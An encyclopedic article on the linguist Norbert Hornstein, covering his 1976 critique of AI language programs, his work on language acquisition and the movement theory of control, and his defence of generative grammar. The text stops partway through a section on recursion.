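# Norbert Hornstein: syntactician and advocate of generative grammar

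## Training in philosophy, a dispute with AI researchers and the move to Maryland (1970s and 1980s)

Norbert Hornstein is a Canadian linguist who trained as a philosopher and works on syntax, the study of how words combine into phrases and sentences. He co-founded the linguistics department at the University of Maryland, according to the university's *Norbert wins Bloomfield Book Award* (2025), and is now professor emeritus there. Linguists know him best for the claim that "John" in "John wants to leave" starts out as the subject of "leave" and moves to its place before "wants". He has also defended the approach to language that Noam Chomsky founded for some fifty years, against artificial intelligence researchers in the 1970s and deep learning enthusiasts in the 2010s. The Linguistic Society of America gave its 2026 Bloomfield Book Award to his book *The Merge Hypothesis*.

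### Generative grammar

Generative grammar, Chomsky's research programme, describes a speaker's knowledge of language as a finite system of rules that yields unboundedly many sentences. Anyone who can say "the dog barked" can also say "Mary said the dog barked" and "Bill thinks Mary said the dog barked". This series has no longest sentence, yet the speaker's brain is finite. Rules that can apply to their own output would account for this. *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (Portelance and Jasbi, 2024) credits Chomsky with the idea of language as a formal system that a human mind or a machine could embody, and traces the early, symbolic wave of AI research partly to that idea. The AI researchers whom Hornstein attacked in 1976 therefore worked in a field that shared some of its origins with generative grammar.

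Generative linguists separate competence, what a speaker knows about the structure of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge in real time. Most listeners cannot understand "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", but it follows the same rule as "the mouse the cat bit ran away", so generative linguists count it as grammatical and attribute the difficulty to memory. Much of the dispute with AI researchers was about whether this separation is legitimate.

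According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, speakers know things about their language that they could not have learned from the speech they heard as children. English questions are the usual example. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" might guess that the first "is" moves to the front. That rule would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, wherever it occurs. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama reported in 1987 that children between three and five made various mistakes with such questions but never this one. Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear the sentences that would distinguish the two rules, so they must be innately disposed to consider only rules that refer to structure. Critics such as Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz have disputed how rare those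 sentences are. Others think a general-purpose learner could reach the right rule from indirect evidence.

Universal grammar (UG) is the inborn capacity that lets a child acquire any human language and limits what grammars are possible. Chomsky uses the term for whatever that capacity turns out to be, so hardly anyone can deny UG outright. People disagree about how much of it is specific to language and how much is part of a general ability to learn.

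In the 1980s the dominant version of the theory was Government and Binding (GB), which had separate modules for case, binding, control and movement. (Movement is the relation by which one phrase occupies two or more positions in a sentence. For example, "what" in "What did Mary buy?" is also the object of "buy".) GB described many languages well, which raised the question of why human minds have these particular modules. Since the early 1990s, linguists in the minimalist program have tried to derive the properties of universal grammar (UG) from fewer and simpler operations, above all Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one.

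### Education and posts

According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Norbert Hornstein*, Hornstein received his doctorate from Harvard in 1979 for a dissertation titled *Philosophical Problems from Linguistics*, with Hilary Putnam and John Rawls as advisers. PhilPeople's *Norbert Hornstein* gives the same year and places the degree in the philosophy department. Both advisers had engaged with Chomsky's work. Putnam, a leading philosopher of mind and language, was an early critic of Chomsky's claims about innateness. Rawls, a political philosopher, had compared the theory of justice to a grammar that captures a speaker's sense of what is grammatical, and had cited Chomsky for the comparison.

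The other steps are poorly documented. Biographical notes list a McGill University degree in 1975, an assistant professorship at Columbia University and a post at Maryland from 1983, but cite no documents for them. The sequence is plausible, but the exact years are unconfirmed. Some aggregator sites credit Hornstein with degrees from Maryland, which the Harvard record contradicts, at least for the doctorate.

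In his blog post *Naturalized philosophy* (2017), Hornstein recalled that when he was in graduate school, philosophers expected good philosophy to be grounded in some "real" discipline outside it. Newton, Einstein, Gödel and Poincaré had joined the philosophical canon, and a philosopher of language had to read Chomsky, whose work often appeared in the leading journals. He said it later took the profession some effort to demote Chomsky to a "philosophical naïf", a phrase he thought was Putnam's. Hornstein was a partisan recalling events from four decades earlier, but his account fits his dissertation's title and helps explain how a philosophy student came to write about grammar.

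Hornstein continued to publish philosophy after his doctorate. In a 1984 article on John Locke's distinction between primary and secondary qualities, he and Arnold Davidson argued that Locke's theory of knowledge came before the atomistic science of the day and fixed its framework but not its details. Two years later, he and the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon speculated on the origins of language. They argued that conditions favouring organisms that can adjust to their surroundings also tend to favour a non-genetic channel for passing on what an individual has acquired, and that human language has the features such a channel would ideally need.

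### The 1976 paper on artificial intelligence

Hornstein was still a graduate student when he entered his first public controversy. By the mid-1970s several laboratories had programs that responded sensibly to typed English, and their builders thought that students of language should pay attention. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described AI as a new style of thinking about cognition that was having an important impact on the study of language. B. Elan Dresher and Hornstein (1976) replied that AI had contributed nothing of scientific value. Their paper, *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence to the scientific study*, took up 78 pages of the journal *Cognition* and criticized work by Marvin Minsky, Roger Schank, Terry Winograd, and the pair Eric Wanner and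 Ronald Kaplan. Dresher became a phonologist at the University of Toronto.

They took their standard from Chomsky, who had distinguished levels of success for a grammar. The host of an interview with Hornstein, in *Touring the Language Faculty* (2014), quoted Andrew Radford's textbook definitions. A grammar is observationally adequate if it correctly predicts which sentences are well formed. It is descriptively adequate if it also gives those sentences the right structure, in a way that accounts for speakers' intuitions about them. It is explanatorily adequate if it does all this with a small set of maximally general principles of mental computation, and a child can learn it in limited time from limited data. A long list of well-formed sentences would be observationally adequate only for the sentences on it, and would be neither descriptively nor explanatorily adequate.

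Dresher and Hornstein then considered the AI researchers' two aims. They did not object to the first, the practical one of building a usable language system, but pointed out that it does not require universal principles. Someone who builds a program to answer questions about one subject can use any shortcut that works there. They thought it misleading to speak of "language understanding" when a program worked only in a very limited context. The second aim was to better understand what language is. They argued that the researchers were bound to fail at this because their theories still grew out of the practical project.

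The last step is weak as a general argument, because a theory with practical origins may still be true. Thermodynamics, for example, grew out of work on steam engines. The case against AI had to rest on the particular programs, where it was stronger.

Winograd's program, SHRDLU, let a user type instructions to a simulated robot that moved blocks on a table, and it could answer questions about what it had done and why. Winograd (1973) observed in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that most earlier attempts had dealt with a single component of language. SHRDLU combined syntax, meaning and reasoning in one running system. For its grammar Winograd drew on systemic grammar, a theory that classifies phrases by the choices a speaker makes. Dresher and Hornstein described the result as a level of syntactic structure and a level of surface structure connected by rules, and objected that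 it avoided the essential questions or settled them arbitrarily. Even if the program handled English questions correctly, it would not explain why English forms them that way, or why no language forms them by reversing the order of the words, since a programmer could have written the reversal rule just as easily. Dresher and Hornstein conceded that the features that made the design useless for linguistics also made it very useful for limited tasks.

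Minsky proposed the "frame", a data structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as a birthday party, with a fixed upper part and lower slots that hold the details of the particular case. Dresher and Hornstein objected that Minsky never defined which frames are possible, how they may be arranged or what may change inside them. Without such limits, a frame can fit any observation, and they concluded that there was "no theory of anything at all".

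They made a related criticism of Schank, who represented meanings as diagrams built from a small set of basic actions and relations. The diagrams for "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John", for example, share a core. Schank had claimed that these diagrams were more than a programming format. They answered that any given diagram was one of infinitely many that would have worked, so Schank's choice of it explained nothing.

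Wanner and Kaplan worked with augmented transition networks, in which a parser moves from state to state as it reads each word and stores partial results. An unrestricted network can carry out any computation, so the formalism alone rules out no grammar. But of the AI work under criticism, this had the best claim to be psychology. Wanner and Michael Maratsos used such a network to predict where in a relative clause a listener's memory would be under most strain, and tested the prediction by interrupting sentences with lists of names to recall. Such work is hard to reconcile with a blanket verdict that AI had nothing to offer psychology.

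### The replies of 1977

Schank and his colleague Robert Wilensky published a thirteen-page reply in *Cognition* the following year, and Dresher and Hornstein responded in three pages. Throughout his work, Schank held that people understand sentences by drawing on memory and knowledge of the world, so a theory of grammar alone misses most of what needs explaining. Other AI researchers at the time argued similarly that linguists should study the procedures people use, including how they handle context and fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. On this view, separating competence from performance excludes the interesting part of the subject from the start.

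Winograd's reply went deeper. He granted many of the technical points against his own work and that of others, but said that his critics used "scientific" to mean "Chomskian". He argued that they had defined the science of language by the goals of one research programme, then criticised work with other goals for failing to meet that definition.

Winograd was right about this. The paper's conclusion follows only if the scientific study of language is the study of competence and how children acquire it, which Dresher and Hornstein stipulated in their opening section. How a listener gets from sound to meaning in half a second is also an empirical question, and generative linguists of the time had little to offer on it. By 1974 the psychologists Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett had reviewed a decade of attempts to match the steps of a grammatical derivation to the effort of understanding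 a sentence, and found the results discouraging.

The technical criticism still stands, and it does not depend on accepting Chomsky's goals. A program that behaves well is evidence about people only if its builder says which of its features are claims about people, and if those claims rule something out. Minsky's frames and Schank's diagrams, as they stood in 1976, ruled out very little. The criticism that the programs were narrow also held up for a long time. Nobody extended SHRDLU much beyond its table of blocks, and Winograd later turned against the approach. That criticism no longer applies to today's language models, which handle open-ended text on nearly any subject. Hornstein took up the complaint about explanation again in the 2010s.

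Both sides continued to cite the exchange. PhilArchive lists 78 works that cite Dresher and Hornstein, including Chomsky's "Rules and Representations" (1980) and Paul Smolensky's 1988 defence of neural-network models. Hornstein continued to write on the subject for a few more years. PhilPeople lists a 1978 commentary with Steven Cushing on software systems and language, and a 1981 review of a collection on the philosophy of AI.

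### Explanation in Linguistics

*Explanation in Linguistics: The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (1981), which Hornstein edited with the linguist David Lightfoot, was in effect an answer to whether generative grammarians could meet the standard of explanatory adequacy they applied to others. The problem is to work out what a child must contribute to get from what the child hears to what an adult knows. It is "logical" because one can state it before doing any experiment with children.

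In their introduction, the editors described three ways in which the evidence available to children falls short. Some of the speech children hear contains slips and unfinished sentences. All of it is finite, while the knowledge they acquire covers an unlimited range. Adults also know things for which they had no evidence as children, such as that a certain string of words is impossible. The editors put most weight on this last point. Every learner has to deal with finite and noisy data, and statistical methods cope with both, but missing evidence is harder to overcome.

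Their best-known example concerns the English word "one". People say "the student with long hair and the one with short hair", but most reject "the student of chemistry and the one of physics". A linguist can explain the contrast by supposing that a noun phrase has layers, and that "one" can replace only a middle layer, between the bare noun and the whole phrase. "Student" combines with "of chemistry" to form a unit at this layer, so "one" cannot replace "student" alone. In "the student with long hair", "student" forms such a unit by itself and "with long hair" attaches to it, so "one" can replace "student".

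Nearly every use of "one" that a child hears is compatible with a simpler rule, that "one" replaces a noun. A child who adopted this rule would accept "the one of physics", which adults reject, and nothing would force her to give the rule up, since nobody corrects sentences she has not yet said. Hornstein and Lightfoot concluded that children never consider the simpler rule, because UG supplies the layered structure in advance.

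Several people have since tested parts of this. In 2003 Jeffrey Lidz, Sandra Waxman and Jennifer Freedman searched recorded speech to children and found that only about two in eight hundred uses of "one" could have settled what the word stands for. They then showed eighteen-month-olds a yellow bottle, followed by a yellow bottle beside a blue one, and asked whether they could see "another one". The infants looked more at the yellow bottle, as they should if "one" stood for "yellow bottle" rather than "bottle". Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl replied in 2004 that a general learner could work this out unaided. They reasoned that if "one" could mean just "bottle", adults should eventually use it for bottles of other colours, so the steady absence of such uses is evidence against that meaning. Pullum, Scholz and two colleagues later challenged the premise with examples from real texts of "one"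 followed by the kind of phrase it supposedly cannot take.

Regier and Gahl's objection does the most damage to the form of the argument, because it lets a learner treat missing evidence as evidence. But their learner already has both readings to choose between, and the origin of those readings still needs explaining. The attack on the data threatens only the example. If speakers do accept "the one of physics", the case for layers has to rest on other constructions. The general argument survives, but its strength depends on its individual cases, each of which needs checking against what children actually hear.

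The volume also included Chomsky's essay "Principles and Parameters in Syntactic Theory", an early statement of the GB view that UG consists of fixed principles and a limited set of options, which the child settles on hearing the local language. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) still contrast this view with gradual statistical learning, and hold that children identify the options of their native language from a few "signature sentences". The book's subtitle, "The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition", also remains in use. Chesi (2026) notes that this problem would be easier if UG restricted how a hierarchical structure can map onto a sequence of words, as Richard Kayne proposed in the 1990s.

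### The Maryland department

Lightfoot and Hornstein became colleagues at the University of Maryland in the 1980s. Lightfoot led the new linguistics department in its early years and later became dean of the graduate school at Georgetown University. The department describes Hornstein as a co-founder, but there is no other public record of how the two divided the work of founding it.

The department that grew from this now covers more than theoretical syntax. Its subject, according to the University of Maryland's *About* page, is a single natural object, the human language faculty, which is the generative view in brief. Its members study this faculty by recording brain activity and eye movements as well as by analysing grammar. The language acquisition laboratory tests over 500 children in a typical year, aged from two months to six years, and the department works with a campus preschool of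 120 children. According to the *Language Science Community* page, the university has over 200 language scientists across more than 20 departments and centres, and had two National Science Foundation grants for graduate training that ran from 2008 to 2021. Lidz, who tested the argument about "one" on infants, now chairs the department.

Howard Lasnik, who has written several works with Chomsky, joined the University of Maryland in 2002 after thirty years at the University of Connecticut. The university's *Howard Lasnik* lists four courses that he and Hornstein taught together between 2009 and 2014, two on general issues in syntax, one on ellipsis and one on dependencies between distant parts of a sentence. They also wrote a paper with Juan Uriagereka, another Maryland syntactician, on "islands", which are phrases that nothing can move out of. (English speakers do not say "What did Mary leave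 because John bought?") Hornstein and Paul Pietroski, a philosopher who also works on meaning, wrote about ambiguities of scope in 2002 and the basic operations of syntax and semantics in 2009. Earlier, Hornstein and Amy Weinberg wrote a 1990 article on logical form, the level of grammatical structure that determines matters such as the scope of "every" and "some".

Neither the Mathematics Genealogy Project nor Neurotree's *Norbert Hornstein* lists any students for him. Both registers rely on submissions, so the missing entries are weak evidence of how many he supervised. He has repeatedly published with younger linguists. Neurotree lists papers with Alex Drummond, Dave Kush, Akira Omaki and Cilene Rodrigues, and a 2005 textbook, *Understanding Minimalism*, with Jairo Nunes and Kleanthes Grohmann.

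The University of Maryland's *Norbert Hornstein* summarises a short note that Hornstein wrote with Bradley Larson. Željko Bošković had proposed a common treatment for two restrictions on movement. One prevents speakers from moving certain modifiers out of a noun phrase. The other, found in many languages, prevents them from moving the object of a preposition without the preposition, which English allows, as in "Who did you talk to?" Larson and Hornstein examined sentences in which most of a question is left unspoken, such as "Mary met someone, but I don't know who". The first restriction disappears in these sentences but the second remains, which is a problem for a common explanation.

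## From logical form to control as movement (1984–2014)

In *Logic as Grammar* (1984), Hornstein applied the argument from language acquisition to meaning. Many philosophers of language explained meaning through truth and reference, which relate words to the world. Hornstein argued that much of what a child needs to know to interpret sentences consists of rules about grammatical structure, which make little use of truth or reference. He therefore classified quantifiers, words such as "every" and "any", by how they behave in sentences. He grouped "a certain" with proper names, for example, because both can be interpreted independently of other quantifiers. "Everyone thinks a certain senator lied" can mean that everyone suspects the same senator.

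### Scope without a special rule

"Someone attended every seminar" can mean that one person went to all the seminars, or that every seminar had someone there, possibly a different person each time. Robert May developed the usual account of this ambiguity in 1977. In it, a rule called quantifier raising silently moves phrases such as "every seminar" to the front of the clause, and the phrase that ends up higher takes wider scope. In *Logical Form: From GB to Minimalism* (1995), Hornstein argued that movement for case already produces both readings, so grammar has no such rule.

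Case is the property that distinguishes "he" from "him". In the early minimalist program, the subject and the object both start inside the verb phrase and move out of it for case. The subject moves to the top of the clause and the object moves to a position just above the verb phrase, though in English nobody hears the object move. Each movement leaves a copy behind, which gives this structure:

someone [every seminar [someone attended every seminar]]

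Only one copy of each phrase survives at logical form. Hornstein required "every seminar" to survive outside the verb phrase, but let either copy of "someone" survive. Keeping the higher copy gives "someone [every seminar [— attended —]]", where "someone" is above "every seminar", so one person went to them all. Keeping the lower copy gives "— [every seminar [someone attended —]]", so each seminar can have had a different attendee.

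Case movement normally stays within a clause. This would explain why "Someone said that Mary attended every seminar" does not readily mean that a different person said so about each seminar. The account works less well for quantifiers inside a larger object, as Christopher Kennedy argued in 1997. In "Mary read a report on every suspect that Bill did", listeners understand "did" as "read a report on". To get that meaning, "every suspect that Bill did" has to move out of the object, but case movement would move the whole object. Many linguists still use quantifier raising, partly because of such sentences.

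### The silent subject

Hornstein next tried to remove PRO, the silent subject of "to leave" in "John wants to leave", from syntactic theory. John is both the one who wants and the one who would leave, but his name appears only once. Linguists call this relation control, and "John" is the controller.

In the 1960s Peter Rosenbaum derived "John wants to leave" from "John wants John to leave" by deleting the second "John". The difficulty, as Boeckx, Hornstein and Nunes describe it in *Control as Movement* (2010), is that "Everyone wants to win" does not mean "Everyone wants everyone to win". GB theorists instead placed PRO in the lower clause from the start, and a separate part of the grammar, the control module, determined whom it referred to.

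They needed two noun phrases because the theta criterion allows each phrase only one theta role. They also assumed a level called D-structure, at which every phrase had its theta role before anything moved. A phrase could therefore never move to pick up a second role.

Chomsky abandoned D-structure in the early 1990s, and minimalists began to build sentences step by step, moving some phrases before adding other words. But Chomsky kept the ban on moving into a theta position. In *Movement and Control* (1999), Hornstein proposed removing the last traces of D-structure, including this ban. He dropped the theta criterion and treated theta roles like features, which a phrase can collect by moving. This let him explain sentences like "John wants to leave" without PRO or the control module. He expanded the theory in the book *Move! A Minimalist Theory of Construal* (2001), where he also applied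 movement to reflexives such as "himself".

John Bowers had already proposed in 1973 that raising and control sentences have the same basic derivation, but the theories of the time ruled this out.

The two derivations run together until the main verb enters:

| Step | "John seems to leave" (raising) | "John wants to leave" (control) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Merge "John" with "leave" | [John leave]; John is the leaver | [John leave]; John is the leaver |
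| 2. Add "to" and move "John" to its subject position | [John to [John leave]] | [John to [John leave]] |
| 3. Add the main verb | [seems [John to [John leave]]]; "seems" has no role for a subject | [John wants [John to [John leave]]]; "John" moves and becomes the wanter too |
| 4. Add tense and move "John" for nominative case | [John [seems [John to [John leave]]]] | [John [John wants [John to [John leave]]]] |
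| 5. Pronounce the highest copy only | John seems to leave | John wants to leave |

The only difference is in step 3. It explains why "My leg appeared to have been pulled" can be about a joke while "My leg attempted to be pulled" cannot. "Attempt" gives its subject a role, and a leg cannot attempt anything.

The theory also determines who the controller is. In "John persuaded Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves because the object of "persuaded" is the nearest position into which the lower subject can move. If John were the one leaving, the lower subject would have to move past that position to become the subject of "persuaded".

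Landau (2003), a hostile critic, conceded in *Obligatory Control Can't be Raising* that Hornstein could explain one contrast in scope. "Someone from New York is likely to win the lottery" can mean that there will probably be some winner from New York, but "Someone from New York is eager to win the lottery" has to be about a particular person. In Hornstein's account, either copy of "someone" can survive at logical form with "likely", but the higher copy must survive with "eager" because only it carries both theta roles. He had earlier used the same choice between copies to explain "Someone attended every seminar".

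### Movement between separate structures

In "John saw Mary before leaving," John is the one who leaves, although "leaving" has no subject of its own. This is harder to explain as movement because "before leaving" is an adjunct, an optional modifier, and phrases cannot normally move out of adjuncts. English speakers reject "Which book did John call Mary after he read?" for this reason.

Hornstein's solution was sideward movement, which Jairo Nunes had developed in his 1995 Maryland dissertation. A grammar that builds sentences step by step has to hold several unfinished pieces at once. In *Minimalism and Control*, Hornstein and Nunes derive sentences like "John saw Mary before leaving" by moving "John" between two such pieces. The grammar first builds "saw Mary" and "before John leaving" separately. It then copies "John" from the second piece and merges the copy with the first, making John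 the one who saw Mary. After that, it attaches "before John leaving" to the verb phrase. Finally, "John" moves to the subject position of the sentence, and the lower copies are not pronounced.

When "John" moves, the before-phrase is not yet an adjunct, so "John" can move out of it. "Which book" cannot move out of the after-phrase, because it has to move to the front of the finished question, and by then the after-phrase has become an adjunct. The analysis also explains why Mary cannot be the one who leaves. When "saw" needs an object, the grammar can either use the new word "Mary" or copy "John". Hornstein assumed that adding a new word takes priority over moving an old one, so "Mary" becomes the object and "John" has to become the subject.

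Landau objected that nothing confines sideward movement to adjuncts. The grammar could copy "John" out of "John to behave himself", use the copy to build "John's friends", and produce "John's friends prefer to behave himself", which is ungrammatical. Hornstein and Nunes suggest that sideward movement is less economical than ordinary movement, but they only sketch how to calculate economy. The derivation of "John saw Mary before leaving" is ingenious, but sideward movement needs an independent limit before it can count as a simplification.

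### The evidence

Hornstein and Nunes argue from what they call the Duck Principle: if two constructions have the same properties, the grammar should generate them in the same way. Controlled subjects resemble the traces left by raising. Both need a nearby antecedent in the sentence, and neither can refer jointly to two separate antecedents. Brazilian Portuguese, unlike English, allows controlled subjects in tensed clauses. It also allows raising out of these clauses, in sentences that translate literally as "The students seem that traveled earlier".

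Hornstein and Nunes concede that Idan Landau's theory handles most of the same facts about equally well. In that theory, which Landau developed from 2000, PRO exists and gets its reference by agreeing with something in the higher clause.

An Italian agreement pattern separates the theories better. The word for "victim", *vittima*, is feminine even when the victim is a man. In "The victim seems to be injured", the participle is feminine too. In her 2004 Maryland dissertation, Cilene Rodrigues showed that the same holds for "The victim tried to be transferred" and "The victim died after being brought to the hospital". But the participle is masculine in "The victim said that being taken to the police station was a bad idea", where the silent subject is inside a subject clause and cannot have moved out. The hospital sentence is awkward for Landau's agreement theory, since agreement should not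 reach into an adjunct.

The most striking evidence is backward control. Maria Polinsky and Eric Potsdam reported in 2002 that speakers of Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, can say the equivalent of "began [the girl to make soup]" to mean that the girl began to make soup. "Girl" has the ergative case that "make" requires of its subject, so it belongs to the lower clause. Yet "began" agrees with an unpronounced feminine subject.

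On the movement theory, Tsez speakers pronounce the lower copy. The traditional theory would have to put PRO in the main clause and its antecedent below it, which grammars generally forbid. For example, "he" cannot refer to John in "He thinks John left".

Landau replied in 2007 that backward control was very rare. In Tsez only two verbs showed it, and verbs like "begin" also have a raising analysis. Alexiadou, Anagnostopoulou and colleagues answered him in *No objections to Backward Control*, published in a 2010 volume that Hornstein edited with Polinsky. Alexiadou and colleagues found that all obligatory control verbs in Greek and Romanian allow backward control.

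Fong (2023), in *A Wholesale Late Merge theory of control*, gives a Greek sentence meaning "Every professor promised their students to give them good grades", in which "every professor" appears in the lower clause. The phrase can still determine whose students they are, although "their students" is in the main clause, so something in the main clause must also represent the professors. Ndebele, a Bantu language, also has backward control, but its main verb does not agree with the shared subject, which is unexpected if a silent copy of the subject has moved into the main clause.

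Speakers of San Lucas Quiaviní Zapotec, a language of Mexico, pronounce both copies, so "Mike wants to eat grasshopper" is literally "wants Mike eat Mike grasshopper". They cannot do this with a longer phrase such as "every girl". Similarly, German dialects that repeat question words allow a doubled "whom" but not a doubled "whose book". A PRO theorist would need a separate rule to copy the controller's sounds onto PRO.

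### Objections and replies

The oldest difficulty for the movement theory is "John promised Mary to leave", where Mary is nearer to "leave" but John is the one who will leave. In *Control is not movement* (2001), Culicover and Jackendoff argued that meaning at least partly determines the controller. Landau added that the exceptions form coherent groups, such as commitments and requests. In "The prisoner asked the guard to smoke one more cigarette", for example, the prisoner hopes to smoke. Hornstein had treated "promise" as a marked exception, which children master late. Landau answered that breaking the distance rule in ordinary movement always makes a sentence impossible, not just unusual.

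Defenders of the theory later proposed that the object of "promise" is inside a phrase with a silent preposition, as if John had promised *to* Mary, and therefore does not block movement. *Not all obligatory control is movement* (2020) challenged this with evidence from Russian, where the objects of such verbs are not prepositional, so the theory wrongly predicts that they can control. Hornstein and Nunes point out that Landau's agreement theory needs a similar exception, because agreement is also normally with the nearest candidate. This is a fair reply to Landau but not to Culicover and Jackendoff, who do not use distance to choose the controller.

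Partial control concerns sentences such as "The chair preferred to gather at six". One person cannot gather, so those who gather must be the chair and others. If "the chair" had moved up from the lower clause, "gather" would have a singular subject. Landau observed that raising never allows the reading in which others join the chair. For example, "The chair appeared to be gathering once a week" is bad.

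Boeckx, Hornstein and Nunes analysed "The chair preferred to gather" as containing a silent companion phrase, "with them". Hornstein and Nunes support this with "The chair can only meet tomorrow", which has no controlled clause but still implies other people, so something other than PRO must be able to supply the missing participants. But this only shows that both sides need an extra assumption. Landau argued against the silent companion phrase in a separate 2016 paper.

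The longest exchange was about Icelandic. Some Icelandic verbs require a particular case, called quirky case, on one of their noun phrases. The verb for "rescue" requires the dative. In the raising sentence "The boys are believed to have been rescued", "the boys" stays dative, but in the control sentence "He hopes to be rescued", "he" must be nominative. Bobaljik and Landau (2009), in *Icelandic Control Is Not A-Movement*, argued that this difference is expected if the raising sentence has one noun phrase and the control sentence has two. Boeckx and Hornstein had suggested in 2006 that a moved phrase shows the last case it receives. Bobaljik and Landau objected that "the boys" should then lose its dative in the raising sentence too.

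Boeckx, Hornstein and Nunes revised the proposal in *Icelandic Control Really Is A-Movement* (2010). Quirky case comes with a particular theta role, so they suggested that receiving a second theta role removes the case. Control adds a second role, unlike raising, so only control would erase the dative. They admitted that this assumption is consistent with the movement theory but does not follow from it.

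They also note that speakers find many of these control sentences doubtful. When Höskuldur Thráinsson asked 17 Icelandic speakers in the 1970s about "I hope not to lack material for the thesis", three found it perfect, nine somewhat questionable and five bad. On the revised theory, these doubts might come from the conflict between quirky case and the second role. The reply removes the contradiction, but it requires a rule for Icelandic that a PRO theorist does not need.

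The passive is still a problem for the theory that control is movement. English speakers accept "John was expected to win the game" but not "John was hoped to win the game", although "John" would move in the same way in both. Hornstein answered in 2000 that the clause under "hope" has an extra outer layer, which prevents its subject from moving out when the main verb is passive. Landau replied that this would also rule out "Mary was persuaded to leave", which is grammatical.

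A related restriction, Visser's generalization, excludes "Mary was promised by John to leave" where John is the one leaving. Hornstein and Polinsky (2010), in *Movement Theory of Control*, attributed this to when "Mary" gets case. In the passive, "Mary" does not yet have case when the lower subject would move past it, so it blocks the movement. In the active, "Mary" already has case and does not block it. Van Urk (2013), in *Visser's Generalization*, showed that the restriction is narrower than linguists had thought and applies only when a pronounced noun phrase agrees with the verb. Dutch and German speakers can say the equivalent of "There was tried to catch squirrels", where the unnamed people who tried are also the ones catching.

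Van Urk derives this from an agreement theory like Landau's, in which a verb that already agrees with "Mary" cannot also link "John" to the lower clause. French poses a further problem for the timing account. "Paul seems to Sam to be cutting potatoes" is bad in French, but "Paul promised Sam to cut potatoes" is good, so a phrase with case can block raising without blocking control. Alex Drummond and Hornstein returned to the generalization in 2014 and again defended movement. Of the main objections, this one gives the agreement theory its clearest advantage.

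In *Control as Movement*, Boeckx and colleagues reply to all such contrasts that control is movement but not raising, just as questions and relative clauses both involve movement but still differ. They also argue that a tight theory may at first miss facts that a looser one easily accommodates. This second argument is reasonable for a new theory but less persuasive with each repair. By 2010 the theory needed a silent preposition for "promise", a silent companion for partial control and a rule to erase case in Icelandic.

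### Control in current work

In *Control* (2024), Landau still rejects movement but has replaced his agreement theory with one in which control arises in two ways. With some verbs, the lower clause acts as a predicate that applies directly to the controller. With others, it applies to a silent element at the edge of the clause, which stands for the controller from that person's own point of view. Landau uses this division to explain why only some verbs allow partial control. For example, one person can "hope to gather" but not "manage to gather".

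Fong tries to combine the two traditions. She starts from the idea that PRO behaves like a pronoun. People say "Microsoft is likely to go up" about its share price, but they don't say "Microsoft claimed that it would go up" or "Microsoft plans to go up" with that meaning. The controlled subject therefore behaves like "it" and not like the trace of raising. In Fong's theory, only a determiner (the category of "the" and "every") starts in the lower clause. It moves to the higher clause, where it receives its second theta role and the noun joins it. What remains in the lower clause is grammatically the same as a pronoun.

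Some languages pronounce that pronoun. In San Martín Peras Mixtec, another language of Mexico, "Juan tried to kill a coyote" has to include a word for "he" before "coyote". In *Obligatorily Overt PRO in San Martín Peras Mixtec*, Ostrove (2026) argues that this pronoun starts out where speakers pronounce it and that the sentence involves no movement. Mixtec speakers use a pronoun where Zapotec speakers repeat the name, so languages may form control sentences in more than one way. Hornstein's analysis would then be right for some languages but wrong as a general theory.

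### Understanding Minimalism

Hornstein's textbook with Nunes and Kleanthes Grohmann, *Understanding Minimalism* (2005), teaches students who already know some GB to argue in the way that led him to give up PRO. A typical chapter sets out the GB analysis of a topic, such as case, theta roles or word order, shows which facts it explains, and then examines which of its assumptions a simpler theory could do without. In exercises throughout the text, students rework the examples under the new assumptions.

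Case is a good example. GB theorists said that a verb or preposition assigns case to a noun phrase that it "governs", but they needed different configurations for subjects and objects. The textbook replaces these with one configuration, in which a noun phrase moves next to the element that checks its case. Students then have to work out what else in GB depended on government, and whether they can explain it without government. This method gives them a clear reason for each change, though it makes minimalism harder to learn for anyone who has not studied GB.

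## Arguing for generative grammar in public (2003–2022)

While defending the movement theory of control to other syntacticians, Hornstein also argued with people who doubted generative grammar altogether. In 2003 he and the philosopher Louise Antony published *Chomsky and His Critics*, in which nine philosophers and a psychologist wrote about Chomsky's work and Chomsky replied to each. Ruth Millikan defended the idea of a public language, a set of conventions that speakers share, whereas Chomsky studies language as something inside each speaker's head. Alison Gopnik, the psychologist, argued that children revise their theories of the world much as scientists do, which would leave less for innate knowledge to explain.

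Two years later Hornstein contributed a chapter on empiricism and rationalism to *The Cambridge Companion to Chomsky*. As he uses the terms, empiricists think the mind acquires knowledge by general learning from experience, while rationalists think it starts with much specific structure. Most of his later public writing is about this disagreement.

He also co-edited *Syntactic Structures after 60 Years* (2018) with Howard Lasnik, Pritty Patel-Grosz and Charles Yang. Its contributors reassess the short 1957 book that made Chomsky's name, and Chomsky added a new commentary. Chomsky had argued in the original book that linguists should stop looking for a "discovery procedure", a mechanical method for extracting a grammar from a collection of utterances, and that a way of telling which of two proposed grammars is better would be enough. Language models have since revived interest in discovery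 procedures.

### Recursion and its critics

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion might be the only part of the language faculty that is unique both to humans and to language. Three years later the linguist Daniel Everett reported that speakers of Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, never put one sentence inside another. Journalists treated this as a refutation of Chomsky.

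Watumull, Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *On recursion*, replied that the critics had confused recursion with embedding. Hornstein was one of the four authors. They took their definition from the mathematics of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, and gave it three parts:

- Computability: a finite rule determines the set of expressions, as opposed to a list. A rule for calculating π determines every digit, although no machine will ever write them all down.
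- Definition by induction: the rule applies to its own earlier results and builds structure as it goes. Merge combines X and Y into {X, Y}, then combines that with Z to give {Z, {X, Y}}.
- Mathematical induction: nothing in the rule itself sets a last step.

They stressed that the rule builds structures, not just strings of words. The string "The boy saw the man with binoculars", for example, has two structures, and the man has the binoculars in only one of them.

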